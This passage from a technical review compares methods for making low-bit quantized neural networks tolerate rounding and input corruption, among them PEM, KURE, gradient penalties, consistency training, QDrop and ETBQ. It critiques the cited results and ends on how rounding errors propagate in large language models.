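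The correction would take little computation, because all output channels at one position of a convolution share the same sum of inputs. Xiao and colleagues don't mention it and write only that "weight re-parameterization" keeps the network efficient. Their networks start from ordinary pretrained weights, which generally don't have a mean of zero in each channel. Without the correction, standardisation changes the network, and the calibration that follows has to repair it.

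### Results on corrupted images

Xiao and colleagues tested PEM on its own with a W4A4 version of the classifier ResNet-50. They quantized it with QDrop, an existing PTQ method, and adapted it with TENT on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. PEM reduced the mean error from 59.44% to 58.04%. Adding the rest of TTAQ, a consistency loss and an adjustment for uneven class frequencies, reduced it to 57.67%, so PEM accounts for 1.40 points of the 1.77-point reduction.

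The gain is probably real, because the error fell for all 15 corruptions. The gain was largest for shot noise (2.94 points) and Gaussian noise (2.78), and smallest for frost (0.16), contrast (0.54) and brightness (0.64). If PEM worked by making the weight errors cancel, it should help most when corruption shifts all of a layer's inputs by the same amount m, because the error in the layer's output then changes by m·ΣΔW. Brightness changes come closest to such a shift, but PEM helped with them less than with most other corruptions, possibly because the adapted batch normalization already corrects for them.

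The comparison doesn't include clean images, so PEM may have produced a better low-bit network in general without making it any less sensitive to corruption. An equal gain of 1.4 points on clean images would show that the improvement was general.

These are the mean errors for the full method on ImageNet-C:

| Precision | ResNet-50, QDrop | ResNet-50, TTAQ | ResNet-18, QDrop | ResNet-18, TTAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
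| W4A4 | 59.44% | 57.67% | 66.35% | 65.17% |
| W3A3 | 67.11% | 62.89% | 71.57% | 69.49% |
| W2A4 | 66.20% | 62.05% | 70.46% | 68.99% |
| W2A2 | 89.41% | 80.59% | 84.37% | 82.71% |

The largest improvement is at W2A2 in ResNet-50, but the network still misclassifies four out of five images. Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of TTAQ separately only at W4A4, so PEM's share of this improvement is unknown. In ResNet-18, the full method gains 1.2 to 2.1 points at every precision.

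The abstract gives a 10.1% reduction in error for 2-bit models on ImageNet-C. In the table, the reduction is 8.82 percentage points compared with QDrop and 9.00 compared with Brecq, another PTQ method. These are 9.9% and 10.0% of those methods' errors, so the abstract's figure is probably a relative reduction, though neither matches exactly. The error on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class photo set, also differs between the text (32.45%) and the table (32.73%). By the table's figure, TTAQ closed about a third of the gap between QDrop's error of 34.53% and the full-precision network's 29.41%.

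Reshaping the weight distribution did slightly better in object detection. On corrupted photographs from the COCO dataset, it raised a W2A4 detector's mean average precision from 8.41% to 10.23%, compared with 12.86% for the full-precision detector.

### Rescaling the channels

Most other methods that reshape weights aim only to make networks tolerate rounding. *Quantization Robust Federated Learning for Efficient Inference on Heterogeneous Devices* (2022) distinguishes this tolerance to noise in the weights or activations from adversarial robustness, which is tolerance to noise in the input. A network that tolerates rounding isn't necessarily adversarially robust, because its low-bit version inherits the original's sensitivity to input changes.

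In *Same, Same But Different*, Meller, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) reshape the weights without changing the network's function. They multiply all the weights of one output channel by a positive factor c and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by c. The two changes cancel because ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x).

Rescaling channels helps when all the channels in a layer share one step size. Suppose a 4-bit quantizer covers activations from 0 to 6, so the step size Δ is 0.4, but one channel never exceeds 0.3. That channel can only take the values 0 and 0.4. Multiplying it by 20 spreads it over all 16 levels, and dividing by 20 in the next layer gives it an effective step of 0.02. The weights usually share a range too, so the method uses the largest factor that fits both ranges.

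Xiao and colleagues cite Meller and colleagues in their derivation, but the two papers use different noise formulas. Meller and colleagues multiply the mean squared input by the mean squared weight error, E(ΔW²), and their measurements in two networks agree well with the prediction. Their formula matches the corrected one above when the weight errors are independent and average zero. PEM's division by σ_W has a similar effect to this rescaling if the channels share a quantization step. If each channel has its own step, the step scales with the weights, so the division makes no difference.

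At eight bits, rescaling reduced the accuracy loss of the image classifier DenseNet-121 from 5.78 to 0.35 points. For one version of MobileNetV2, the loss fell from 42.68 to 2.1 points, and to 0.61 when Meller and colleagues also corrected the biases. ResNet-50 had lost only 0.25 points before rescaling and didn't improve. None of these tests perturbed the images, but there is reason to expect some benefit when images are perturbed, because an activation that crosses a threshold in the rescaled channel jumps by the equivalent of 0.02 instead of 0.4.

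### Making the errors cancel

*Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization* (Park, Jang and Park, 2022) focuses on the second term of the corrected formula, μ²·(ΣΔW)². This term matters after a ReLU because the activations can't be negative, so their mean μ is above zero. It also grows quickly if the weight errors share a bias. If N weights are all too high by b, the term equals μ²N²b², whereas unrelated errors of size b would give about μ²Nb².

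Their remedy is a penalty during full-precision training that makes each channel's weights symmetric around zero. It sorts the weights and pairs the smallest with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. It then adds each pair and totals the absolute values of the results. A channel with weights (−2, −1, 1, 2) gets no penalty because both pairs sum to zero. A channel with weights (3, −1, −1, −1) has the pairs (−1, 3) and (−1, −1), which sum to 2 and −2, so it gets a penalty even though its mean is zero.

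A symmetric quantizer rounds w and −w to opposite values, so if the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the rounded weights also add up to zero. Standardisation alone does not guarantee this. The penalty has no direct effect on the first term, σ²·Σ(ΔW)². To reduce that term, Park and colleagues pass each weight through a tanh function, which limits the range that the quantizer has to cover. They combine this with sharpness-aware training, which favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

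Park and colleagues define robustness as keeping accuracy across different bit widths and quantization methods. They use the standard CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets and don't mention perturbed inputs in their experimental set-up.

### Penalising the shape of the distribution

Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quantization*, push the weights towards a uniform distribution, which makes good use of evenly spaced levels. They measure the shape with the kurtosis,

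E[((W − μ_W)/σ_W)⁴]

which is 1.8 for a uniform distribution and 3 for a normal one. Their penalty, called KURE, is the squared difference between each layer's kurtosis and 1.8, averaged over the layers.

KURE is mainly meant to make networks tolerate a slightly wrong step size, because different chips implement quantization differently. Changing the step size by 2% cut the accuracy of a 4-bit network trained with QAT from 68.3% to below 10% without KURE, but caused only a modest loss with it.

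Shkolnik and colleagues also offer a proof that uniform weights are less sensitive to the step size than normal ones, but it contains errors. It gives the squared error of normal weights a negative second derivative at its minimum, which is impossible. For uniform weights, it replaces the best step with an approximation where the error curve is much flatter. A corrected calculation at four bits reverses the result. A small change ε in the step adds about 4ε² to the squared error of uniform weights but only 0.75ε² for normal weights.

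Uniform weights still have less total error than normal weights, because their error is only a third as large to begin with. If both distributions have variance 1, uniform weights have a squared error of 0.0060 when their step is 10% too small, while normal weights have 0.0105 even with the best step. The practical advantage of uniform weights therefore seems to come from smaller rounding errors in general.

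### Penalising the gradient

Another approach accepts the rounding errors and tries to make the loss insensitive to them. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, start from the fact that rounding moves each weight by at most Δ/2. To a first approximation, the loss can then rise by at most

(Δ/2)·‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and Δ is 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05. Adding ‖∇L‖₁ to the training loss, for both weights and activations, lowers this limit at every bit width. Training requires gradients of gradients, which increased the time per epoch for ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 33 minutes to 4 hours 45 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used the penalty only in the last 15 epochs or in a separate fine-tuning stage.

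On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of a W4A4 network similar to VGG from 11.47% to 85.99%. The gain penalty from Defensive Quantization reached only 30.86%. On ImageNet, Shkolnik and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with KURE, and these are the accuracies for ResNet-18:

| Penalty | Full precision | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 70.07% | 69.92% | 66.39% | 0.22% |
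| Gradient, stronger | 64.02% | 63.76% | 61.19% | 55.32% |
| KURE | 70.3% | 70.2% | 70% | 66.9% |

The comparison at W4A4 is unfair to the gradient penalty because the two groups used different PTQ methods. Without any penalty, the method used for the KURE results already reached 59.8%, while the simpler method Alizadeh and colleagues used reached 0.30%. KURE added 7.1 points at W4A4, and at W3A3 it added 13 points in ResNet-18 and 28.1 in ResNet-50.

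Neither paper tested attacks or corrupted images. In theory, the gradient penalty is more likely to help with them, because its formula is the one behind FGSM, with weights in place of pixels. The penalty also covers the activations, and if the loss has a small gradient at the first layer's output, its gradient at the input is small too, unless the first layer's weights are large.

Alizadeh and colleagues provide some visual evidence for this. They took random two-dimensional slices through the space of images around a test image and coloured each point by the predicted class. The region around the image where the prediction stayed the same was larger in the penalised network, including its low-bit version. But these are only a few examples in random directions, and an attacker would look for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

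### Pushing weights towards the thresholds

Keeping the rounded weights close to the originals may not even be necessary. During QAT, weights often oscillate between two neighbouring levels, which many researchers regard as a flaw. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, argue that oscillation is what makes QAT work, and they cause it deliberately. Their penalty is

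(λ/2)·[E(Q(W)²) − E(W²)]

for each layer, where λ sets its strength. With straight-through gradients, this penalty pushes a weight away from its nearest level. If the levels are whole numbers, a weight of 0.7 moves down until it passes 0.5. It then rounds to 0 instead of 1, and the penalty pushes it back up.

Apart from the factor λ/2, this term is the second bracket of Xiao and colleagues' objective, the difference in mean squares. They want this difference to be zero so that rounding does less damage to the output. But when Wenshøj and colleagues add it to the training loss, the weights gather at the thresholds, where rounding moves them the furthest. Training on it therefore increases the weight error that, according to PEM's derivation, it should reduce.

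Networks trained with the penalty still work well after rounding to three or four bits. Wenshøj and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and rounded only its weights. At three bits, the network trained with the penalty reached 84.94% accuracy, close to the 85.69% from QAT, while ordinary PTQ gave 10.28%. When they then rounded the same networks to four bits, the one trained with the penalty reached 87.56% and the one from QAT only 17.42%. With just three weight values, the penalty did much worse than QAT, at 44.59% compared with 77.02%. A likely explanation for the successes is that a weight near a threshold has to work with either of two levels during training, so the rest of the network learns to tolerate the difference. Wenshøj and colleagues didn't test whether the networks also tolerate changes in the images.

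## Does training for consistent outputs make low-bit networks steadier?

Training for consistent outputs probably makes low-bit networks steadier under small random changes, but the evidence is thin. A consistency loss penalises a network for giving different outputs for two versions of the same input. In one study, a low-bit ResNet-18 trained with such a loss varied less under random noise than one trained without it. On corrupted images, adding a consistency loss during calibration lowered the error by only 0.16 percentage points. Most of the published gains are in accuracy on ordinary images, and the largest depend on a weak baseline.

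### Consistency during calibration

Xiao and colleagues follow PEM, their weight standardisation step, with Perturbation Consistency Reconstruction (PCR). Like many PTQ methods, PCR quantizes a network one block (a short run of layers) at a time:

1. Run the calibration images through the blocks that already have low precision. Call the resulting activations X.
2. Make a second copy, X + ε, where ε is a small random perturbation.
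3. Pass both copies through the newly quantized block and then through the rest of the network, which still has full precision. This gives a prediction p for X and a prediction p′ for X + ε.
4. Adjust the block's quantization parameters to reduce

½[L(f, p) + L(f, p′)] + KL(p, p′)

Here f is the full-precision network's output on the original image, and L measures how far a prediction is from it.

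Suppose there are two classes and the full-precision network gives the correct one a probability of 0.80. One low-bit version gives it 0.75 on both the original and perturbed copies. Another gives it 0.75 on the original copy and 0.85 on the perturbed one. All four predictions differ from the 0.80 target by 0.05, but the KL term is 0 for the first version and 0.034 for the second. A quantization error that stays the same when the input changes adds nothing to the KL term or the interaction term.

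PCR gives both copies the same target, even though the full-precision network would itself respond to the perturbation. The loss is therefore lowest when the interaction term cancels the inherited change and the output doesn't move, rather than when the term is merely small. Calibration has limited ability to do this, because it adjusts one block's quantization without retraining the network. The later blocks are also unrounded at that point, so the loss doesn't include their rounding thresholds.

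In the W4A4 ResNet-50 test from the previous section, adding PCR to PEM lowered the mean error on ImageNet-C from 58.04% to 57.88%, though the error rose slightly for five of the 15 corruptions. The error fell most for motion blur, by 1.14 points. It fell by 0.68 points for Gaussian noise and 0.10 for impulse noise, and rose by 0.28 for shot noise. If random perturbations during calibration protected the network from random noise, the error should have fallen most for these three noise corruptions.

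The error rates are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000 images per corruption and a standard error of about 0.7 points for each. Testing on the same images before and after makes the difference more precise than that, but the table reports no repeated runs, so 0.16 points could easily be chance. PCR also introduces matching to the full-precision output, an idea from the earlier method PD-Quant, so even a real gain may not come from consistency.

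The choice of PTQ method can matter far more. Cha and colleagues quantized the vision transformer ViT-B to W4A4 with AdaLog and with PTQ4ViT. Without any adaptation, the model classified 47.30% of corrupted images correctly with AdaLog and 18.93% with PTQ4ViT.

### Consistency during training

QAT leaves more room for a consistency loss, because all the weights can change. Pang and colleagues call their version Consistency Regularization. It uses two low-bit copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Each training step works as follows:

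1. Make two randomly altered views of each image, by flipping it, shifting it or changing its colours.
2. Run the student on one view and the teacher on the other.
3. Update the student to reduce

−log(student's probability for the correct class) + λ · KL(student, teacher)

4. Move the teacher's weights and step sizes slightly towards the student's.

The paper gives the teacher update as w_T ← 0.999·w_T + w_S. This would make the teacher's weights grow towards 1,000 times the student's, so the last term presumably needs a factor of 0.001. With that factor, the teacher's weights are an average of the student's over roughly the last 1,000 training steps, or about five passes through CIFAR-10.

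The averaging also smooths out weights that oscillate between two levels. Pang and colleagues present this smoothing as an advantage, whereas Wenshøj and colleagues caused such oscillation on purpose.

The weight λ of the penalty starts low because the early teacher is a poor guide. For the first 50 epochs it follows

λ = 40 · exp(−5[1 − (t/50)²])

where t is the epoch, and then it stays at 40. It is 0.27 at the start, 0.94 at epoch 25 and 6.6 at epoch 40, so most of the rise happens in the last ten epochs. Starting at 40 straight away lowered accuracy from 89.97% to 89.00%.

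The KL term needs no labels, so the student can also learn from unlabelled images. With 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a W2A4 ResNet-18 reached 79.06% accuracy with LSQ. Consistency training with another 500 unlabelled images raised this to 81.90%, and with 40,000 it reached 83.20%. Pang and colleagues point out that this beats the full-precision network's 77.67%. But that network had ordinary training, which can't use unlabelled images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of precision.

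### How much accuracy the training adds

These are the accuracies at W4A4 when all the images have labels. Distillation trains the low-bit network to copy the outputs of a separate teacher network:

| Dataset and network | Full precision | LSQ | Distillation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.72% | 86.69% | 88.86% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 85.52% | 82.39% | 84.77% | 86.23% |
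| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.40% | 75.30% | 74.70% | 75.34% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 70.22% | 68.63% | 70.96% | 69.40% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.00% | 71.10% | – | 70.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.00% | 76.70% | – | 76.93% |

The 3.79-point gain given in the abstract is over LSQ in the top row. That LSQ result is suspiciously low, because LSQ reached 88.36% on the same task at W2A4, with much coarser weights. The gain over distillation in that row is 1.62 points. At W2A4, the gain is 1.54 points over LSQ and 1.07 over distillation.

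The full-precision baseline is weak too. ResNet-20, a much smaller network, reached 92.60% on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Elthakeb and colleagues. Almost any extra regularisation can help when a baseline has this much room for improvement. Pang and colleagues don't report a full-precision network trained with the same consistency loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain is related to rounding.

The advantage almost disappears on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ResNet-18 gained 0.04 points over LSQ on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.25 on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 gained 0.23 on ImageNet. Both MobileNets did worse with consistency training than with distillation on CIFAR-100.

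The choice of alterations also affects accuracy. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 89.19% with flips alone and 89.90% with flips, shifts and colour changes. Replacing the colour changes with rotations lowered accuracy to 88.22%, slightly below ordinary W2A4 training with LSQ.

### Output variance under noise

The most direct evidence on steadiness is the Gaussian-noise test, in which LSQ's output varied more than the full-precision network's. Pang and colleagues report that consistency training suppressed this variation. They suggest that successive layers absorb the perturbation, but they measured only the final output. The training views didn't include Gaussian noise, so some steadiness may have carried over to a new kind of change.

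Smaller logits could also explain the result, since the variance depends on their scale. The teacher receives a different view and its predictions are rarely completely certain, so training the student to match them discourages extreme logits.

*Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (Pang and Cai, 2025) gives some reason to suspect such an effect. In its version of the noise test, both the LSQ network and the full-precision network became less stable as training went on. The change in the full-precision network can't be due to rounding, but growing logits can explain it.

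Neither paper tests its networks against adversarial attacks. Random flips and shifts rarely change an image in the direction that harms a network most, so a low consistency loss doesn't show that the network is steady in that direction. Replacing one of the views with an attacked image would turn the method into a form of adversarial training, which improved accuracy under multi-step attacks in the experiments with gain penalties.

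### Is consistency the same as flatness?

Pang and colleagues also claim that minimising the consistency loss is equivalent to finding a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the training loss changes little when the weights change. This would be useful if true, because rounding is a change to the weights. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the consistency loss is near zero, changing an image barely changes the prediction, so it barely changes the training loss.
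2. Any change to an image has the same effect as some change to the weights.
3. The training loss therefore barely changes when the weights change.

The second step comes from Wei, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *QDrop*, who use it for rounded activations. If rounding turns an activation a into a(1 + u), then

w · [a(1 + u)] = [w(1 + u)] · a

so the rounding has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 1 + u. In the earlier 3-bit example, an activation of 2.0 rounds to 1.714, which is equivalent to shrinking the weight by 14%. An activation of 0.45 rounds to 0.857, which is equivalent to enlarging the same weight by 90%. The equivalent weight change depends on the input. Wei and colleagues keep track of this by writing the change as v(x), and they describe the result as flatness for perturbations "related to input data".

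Pang and colleagues omit this dependence, which makes their third step fail. Flatness, like the Hessian, concerns the same weight change applied to every image.

A network can give consistent outputs across altered views of an image and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose the output is 100x₁ − 100x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every image and every altered view. The output is always 0, so the consistency loss is at its minimum. But if x₁ = 1, a 1% change in the first weight changes the output by 1. The consistency loss can't detect this sensitivity because x₁ and x₂ never differ in the views it compares.

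Flatness doesn't guarantee consistency either. At a minimum of the training loss, a small weight change that raises the loss on some images lowers it on others, so the average hardly moves. But each image can be changed in a direction that raises its own loss, so the effects of image changes don't have to cancel out.

The proof also requires the image perturbation to reach every layer. Pang and colleagues support this with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but that product is only an upper limit on growth, so it can't show that a perturbation persists. They attribute the weaker MobileNet results on CIFAR-100 to smaller Lipschitz constants there, but the constant they report for the first layer of MobileNetV1 is larger on CIFAR-100 (25.46) than on CIFAR-10 (5.95).

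Consistency training may still lead to flatter minima in practice. Pang and colleagues compared the largest Hessian eigenvalues of three networks and judged theirs the flattest. This observation covers only one network and doesn't follow from the proof.

### Switching the rounding on and off

QDrop itself shows how noise can help without any consistency loss. Earlier methods tuned the rounding of the weights, block by block, while the activations still had full precision. The weights then had no chance to compensate for rounded activations. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of doing the tuning and measured accuracy on ImageNet after rounding everything:

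| Activations during tuning | ResNet-18, W2A2 | ResNet-50, W2A2 | MobileNetV2, W3A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All full precision | 18.88% | 4.34% | 5.83% |
| Rounded up to and including the current block | 45.74% | 46.98% | 50.71% |
| Rounded in earlier blocks only | 48.07% | 49.07% | 51.20% |

Rounding the activations during tuning helps a lot, but rounding only some of them works slightly better than rounding all of them. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With only about 1,000 calibration images, the weights can adapt too closely to the rounding errors on those images.

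QDrop therefore chooses at random, for each activation in every pass, whether to keep the full-precision value or use the rounded one. The weights then have to work with many combinations of rounding errors instead of one.

This may also help with changed inputs. Xiao and colleagues report ImageNet-C error rates for QDrop and for Brecq, which tunes with full-precision activations. For ResNet-50, QDrop's error was lower than Brecq's by 0.20 points at W4A4, 2.35 at W3A3, 1.33 at W2A4 and 0.18 at W2A2. These gains are mostly larger than PCR's, but the table doesn't include errors on clean images, so QDrop may produce a better network overall.

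### Noise in the activations

In Feature-Perturbed Quantization (FPQ), Pang and Cai add random noise to the input of each convolutional layer with probability p during QAT. The noise is drawn uniformly from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, the same range as the rounding error. They also rescale the outputs of every layer in the student and a full-precision teacher to mean 0 and variance 1, and penalise the squared difference between them.

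A single linear unit shows why such noise could make a network steadier. Let its output be kx and its target y, and add noise with mean zero and variance σ² to x. The average squared error becomes

(kx − y)² + k²σ²

The added term k²σ² penalises the unit's gain, so training with noise favours smaller gains. If k = 3 and Δ = 0.4, then σ² = Δ²/12 = 0.0133 and the penalty is 0.12. Unlike the penalty in Defensive Quantization, this one doesn't push small gains up towards 1.

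Pang and Cai justify FPQ differently. For noise δ in the weights, with mean zero and variance σ², the average loss is approximately

L(w) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. Minimising the average loss thus favours flat minima. But this formula describes noise in the weights, and FPQ adds noise to the activations. They chose the activations because noise there produced smaller gradients, which the approximation requires. What activation noise penalises directly is the curvature of the loss with respect to the activations. For steadiness under input changes, that is the more useful target, because a changed image reaches the later layers as changed activations. Pang and Cai did find a lower Hessian trace than with LSQ in both networks they examined.

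If the noise is added before rounding, it also acts as dither. In the 3-bit example, an activation of 0.40 always rounds to 0 without noise. With noise of up to half a step either way, it rounds to 0.857 in 47% of passes and to 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.40. This makes the layer smooth on average during training, but the jumps return in the deployed network because it has no noise.

Noise in one layer can also shift the average activation in the next. If a ReLU's input is 0 and the noise is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the output is 0.1 or 0, so it averages 0.05 instead of 0. Pang and Cai argue that a low p, the chance that each layer receives noise, avoids this bias. With p = 0.1, the chance that ten layers all receive noise is only one in ten billion. But a single noisy layer can cause a shift, and at the same p, at least one of the ten layers receives noise in 65% of passes.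 A low p does reduce the bias by making noise rarer, but by much less than their calculation suggests.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with a W2A4 ResNet-18, the teacher contributed more than the noise:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSQ | 88.36% |
| LSQ with noise | 89.30% |
| LSQ with teacher | 89.66% |
| LSQ with both | 89.92% |

When training already uses a teacher, adding the noise improves accuracy by only 0.26 points. Accuracy stayed between 89.48% and 89.92% for every p from 0 to 1, and with 10,000 test images, chance could explain most of that range. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 at W4A4 reached 75.84% with FPQ, compared with 75.30% with LSQ. But with 4-bit activations, FPQ lowered the accuracy of both MobileNets by 0.45 to 1.08 points.

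Training with noise helps much more when the test uses the same kind of noise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks for analog hardware, which disturbs the calculation itself. Training with Gaussian noise raised its robustness score by a factor of 6 to 19 in the three cases it compares, far more than quantization did. Combining the two brought no further gain. Its quantization experiments include LeNet-5, which has only a few layers, and in Tarawneh's experiments the benefit of noise-aware training faded as networks got deeper.

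### Flattening the network before quantization

Training can also add noise even earlier, while the network has full precision. In *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, Xia, Pang and Deng (2025) propose training a network under simulated rounding errors and then applying ordinary PTQ. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its numbers aren't reliable. One results table repeats the baseline accuracies from Pang and Cai's paper under the names of different methods, and the discussion of that table is a placeholder.

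A more complete version of the idea is Efficient Tuning Before Quantization (ETBQ), from Xia, Pang and Sabir (2026), in *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models*. Four of the draft's W4A4 accuracies reappear there as W2A4 results for the same settings, which is another reason to use only the later figures. ETBQ starts from a trained network and works in four stages:

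1. At the start of each epoch, simulate the quantizer and measure the mean and variance of its errors in the weights and activations.
2. In each training step, draw random errors with the same mean and variance, and add them to the weights and to some of the activations.
3. Compute the gradient with these errors in place, but apply the update to the clean full-precision weights.
4. Average the weights over the later epochs, then quantize the result with any PTQ method.

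ETBQ treats weight errors differently because rounding errors in a channel can have a non-zero mean, and adding the same bias at every step would push the weights off course. It adds the current random error minus the previous one, so that the added error has mean zero. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, so the network trains under somewhat larger random errors than rounding causes. But it never trains under the constant part of the error, which the real quantizer introduces.

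With QDrop as the PTQ method, these are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | W4A4 | W4A4 with ETBQ | W2A4 | W2A4 with ETBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.83% | 68.46% | 63.86% | 64.62% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.29% | 75.35% | 70.73% | 71.88% |
| MobileNetV1 | 60.71% | 64.26% | 12.23% | 18.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 58.57% | 64.81% | 41.11% | 49.64% |

The full-precision accuracies changed by less than 0.4 points, so the large gains in the MobileNets must come from a better tolerance of rounding. These gains required 80 more epochs on the full ImageNet training set, which removes much of PTQ's convenience. The tests use ordinary images, so they measure tolerance of quantization error but not sensitivity to input changes. The activation noise could reduce that sensitivity too, because it penalises gain in the same way as the noise in FPQ.

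Flatness explains only part of the improvement. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ETBQ cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue by a factor of about six, from 346.64 to 55.44, but the accuracy lost to W2A4 rounding fell only from 2.99 to 1.75 points. Xia and colleagues call the link a correlation, not causal proof. As in the earlier Hessian example, rescaling the weights can also change the eigenvalue without changing the network's function, and larger weights have larger rounding errors.

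Averaging the weights achieves much of the gain without simulating rounding errors. In the same CIFAR-100 test, ETBQ raised W2A4 accuracy from 76.47% to 78.06%, and averaging alone raised it to 77.22%, almost half of the improvement. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that language models also degraded less when quantized if saved copies of their weights were averaged first.

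## Do large language models show the same effect?

Large language models show the effect only in part. Rounding errors grow as they pass through the model, but trained models cancel much of this growth. The few experiments that reword or misspell prompts have not found quantized models to be consistently more sensitive than their unquantized originals. These experiments mostly test models in which only the weights are rounded, so we know very little about how low-bit activations affect the result.

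### The smallest change to a prompt is a large one

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. A token can only be swapped for another token, whereas a pixel can change by one level in 255. The smallest possible changes to a prompt are therefore edits such as a typo, a synonym or a different word order. A single typo can change how the model splits a word, which replaces several vectors at once.

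In the even-spread calculation, rounding enlarges small shifts the most, while a shift of 2.3 steps grows by only 2%. If the vectors of the altered tokens move by several steps, rounding adds little to their change. The vectors at other positions change later, when the attention layers pass information between tokens. Those changes can be small, so rounding thresholds may matter more for them.

The experimenter also has to choose changes that preserve the meaning. A typo shouldn't alter the answer, but adding the word "not" should.

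### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few activation channels take much larger values than the rest. If the largest value sets the quantization range, as in the min–max rule, these outliers widen the step for every channel that shares the range.

Suppose most activations lie between −1 and 1, but one channel reaches 60. An 8-bit quantizer with 127 positive levels then has a step of 60/127, or about 0.47. The ordinary channels can take only five values (−0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0.94), so a small change that crosses a threshold becomes a jump of almost a quarter of their range. At four bits, with seven positive levels, the step is about 8.6 and all the ordinary activations round to zero, which removes both small perturbations in those channels and the information they carried.

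*LoaQ* (2025) describes two common remedies. SmoothQuant and AWQ balance the scales of weights and activations, much like the channel rescaling by Meller and colleagues. Dividing the outlier channel by 30 reduces the 60 to 2, but makes the matching weights 30 times larger and harder to round. QuaRot uses a Hadamard transform, a rotation that mixes all the channels equally. In a layer with 4,096 channels, the value of 60 then contributes only 60/√4,096 ≈ 0.94 to each.

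Tarawneh found that extreme activations became more common with depth in residual convolutional networks but didn't by themselves make quantization unusually harmful. Those networks were image classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models with much larger outliers.

### How soon two answers diverge

A language model generates one token at a time and adds each new token to its input. If quantization changes one token, the original and quantized models continue from different texts, and every later token can differ.

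Suppose rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing the top-ranked token at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that a 1,000-token answer stays identical is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Measured rates can be much higher. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* compares Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, with a version whose weights use NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from Nvidia. Given the same text, the two versions had different top predictions for the next token at 8.3% of positions in school maths problems, 10.7% in web text and 12.7% in Wikipedia articles. If a rate of 8.3% applied independently at every step, 42% of answers would still be identical after ten tokens, and about 1% after fifty.

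Answers that a model generates itself probably diverge more slowly. People wrote most of the test text, and the next word in such text is often hard to predict, so the top two tokens may be nearly tied. When a model continues its own answer, one token is more often clearly the most likely. Changes may also cluster in certain answers. If each token had a 1% chance of changing in a tenth of answers and no chance in the rest, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but 90% of 1,000-token answers would stay identical.

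Rounding can change a model's answers without making them worse. The same NVFP4 rounding reduced Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points. Two scores rose slightly, and most of the loss came from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. Accuracy there fell from 72.85% to 70.48%. These benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how good a long answer is after it has diverged.

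Exact matching is a poor measure of prompt sensitivity because rewording a question can change the wording of any model's answer. Experimenters usually check whether the answer is still correct instead. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a fair test needs several samples per prompt.

### Why rounding errors grow slowly

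*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* also follows the error through the 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B. Each block adds an update to its input. If e is the error that a block inherits and u is the error in its update, the total error afterwards satisfies

‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2e·u

Suppose e = (1, 0). Adding u = (−0.3, 0.4), which partly opposes e, reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.65. Adding a vector of the same length at right angles to e would instead raise the squared error from 1 to 1.25.

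In the first 48 blocks, the last term cancelled 50.2% of the growth that the ‖u‖² terms would have caused. A copy of the model with random, untrained weights had almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large. Rounding changed the weights of both models by nearly the same proportion, so the difference must come from training. New errors also opposed inherited errors when the activations were 4-bit, with or without 4-bit weights.

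To test whether the cancellation matters, the researchers recomputed the activations in blocks 17 to 48 with each new error turned at right angles to the inherited one. The new errors kept their original lengths, but the final relative error was 2.94 times as large. Reversing the direction of the opposing errors made it 8.41 times as large. The worst-case bound in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* can't account for this cancellation because it adds the lengths of errors and ignores their directions.

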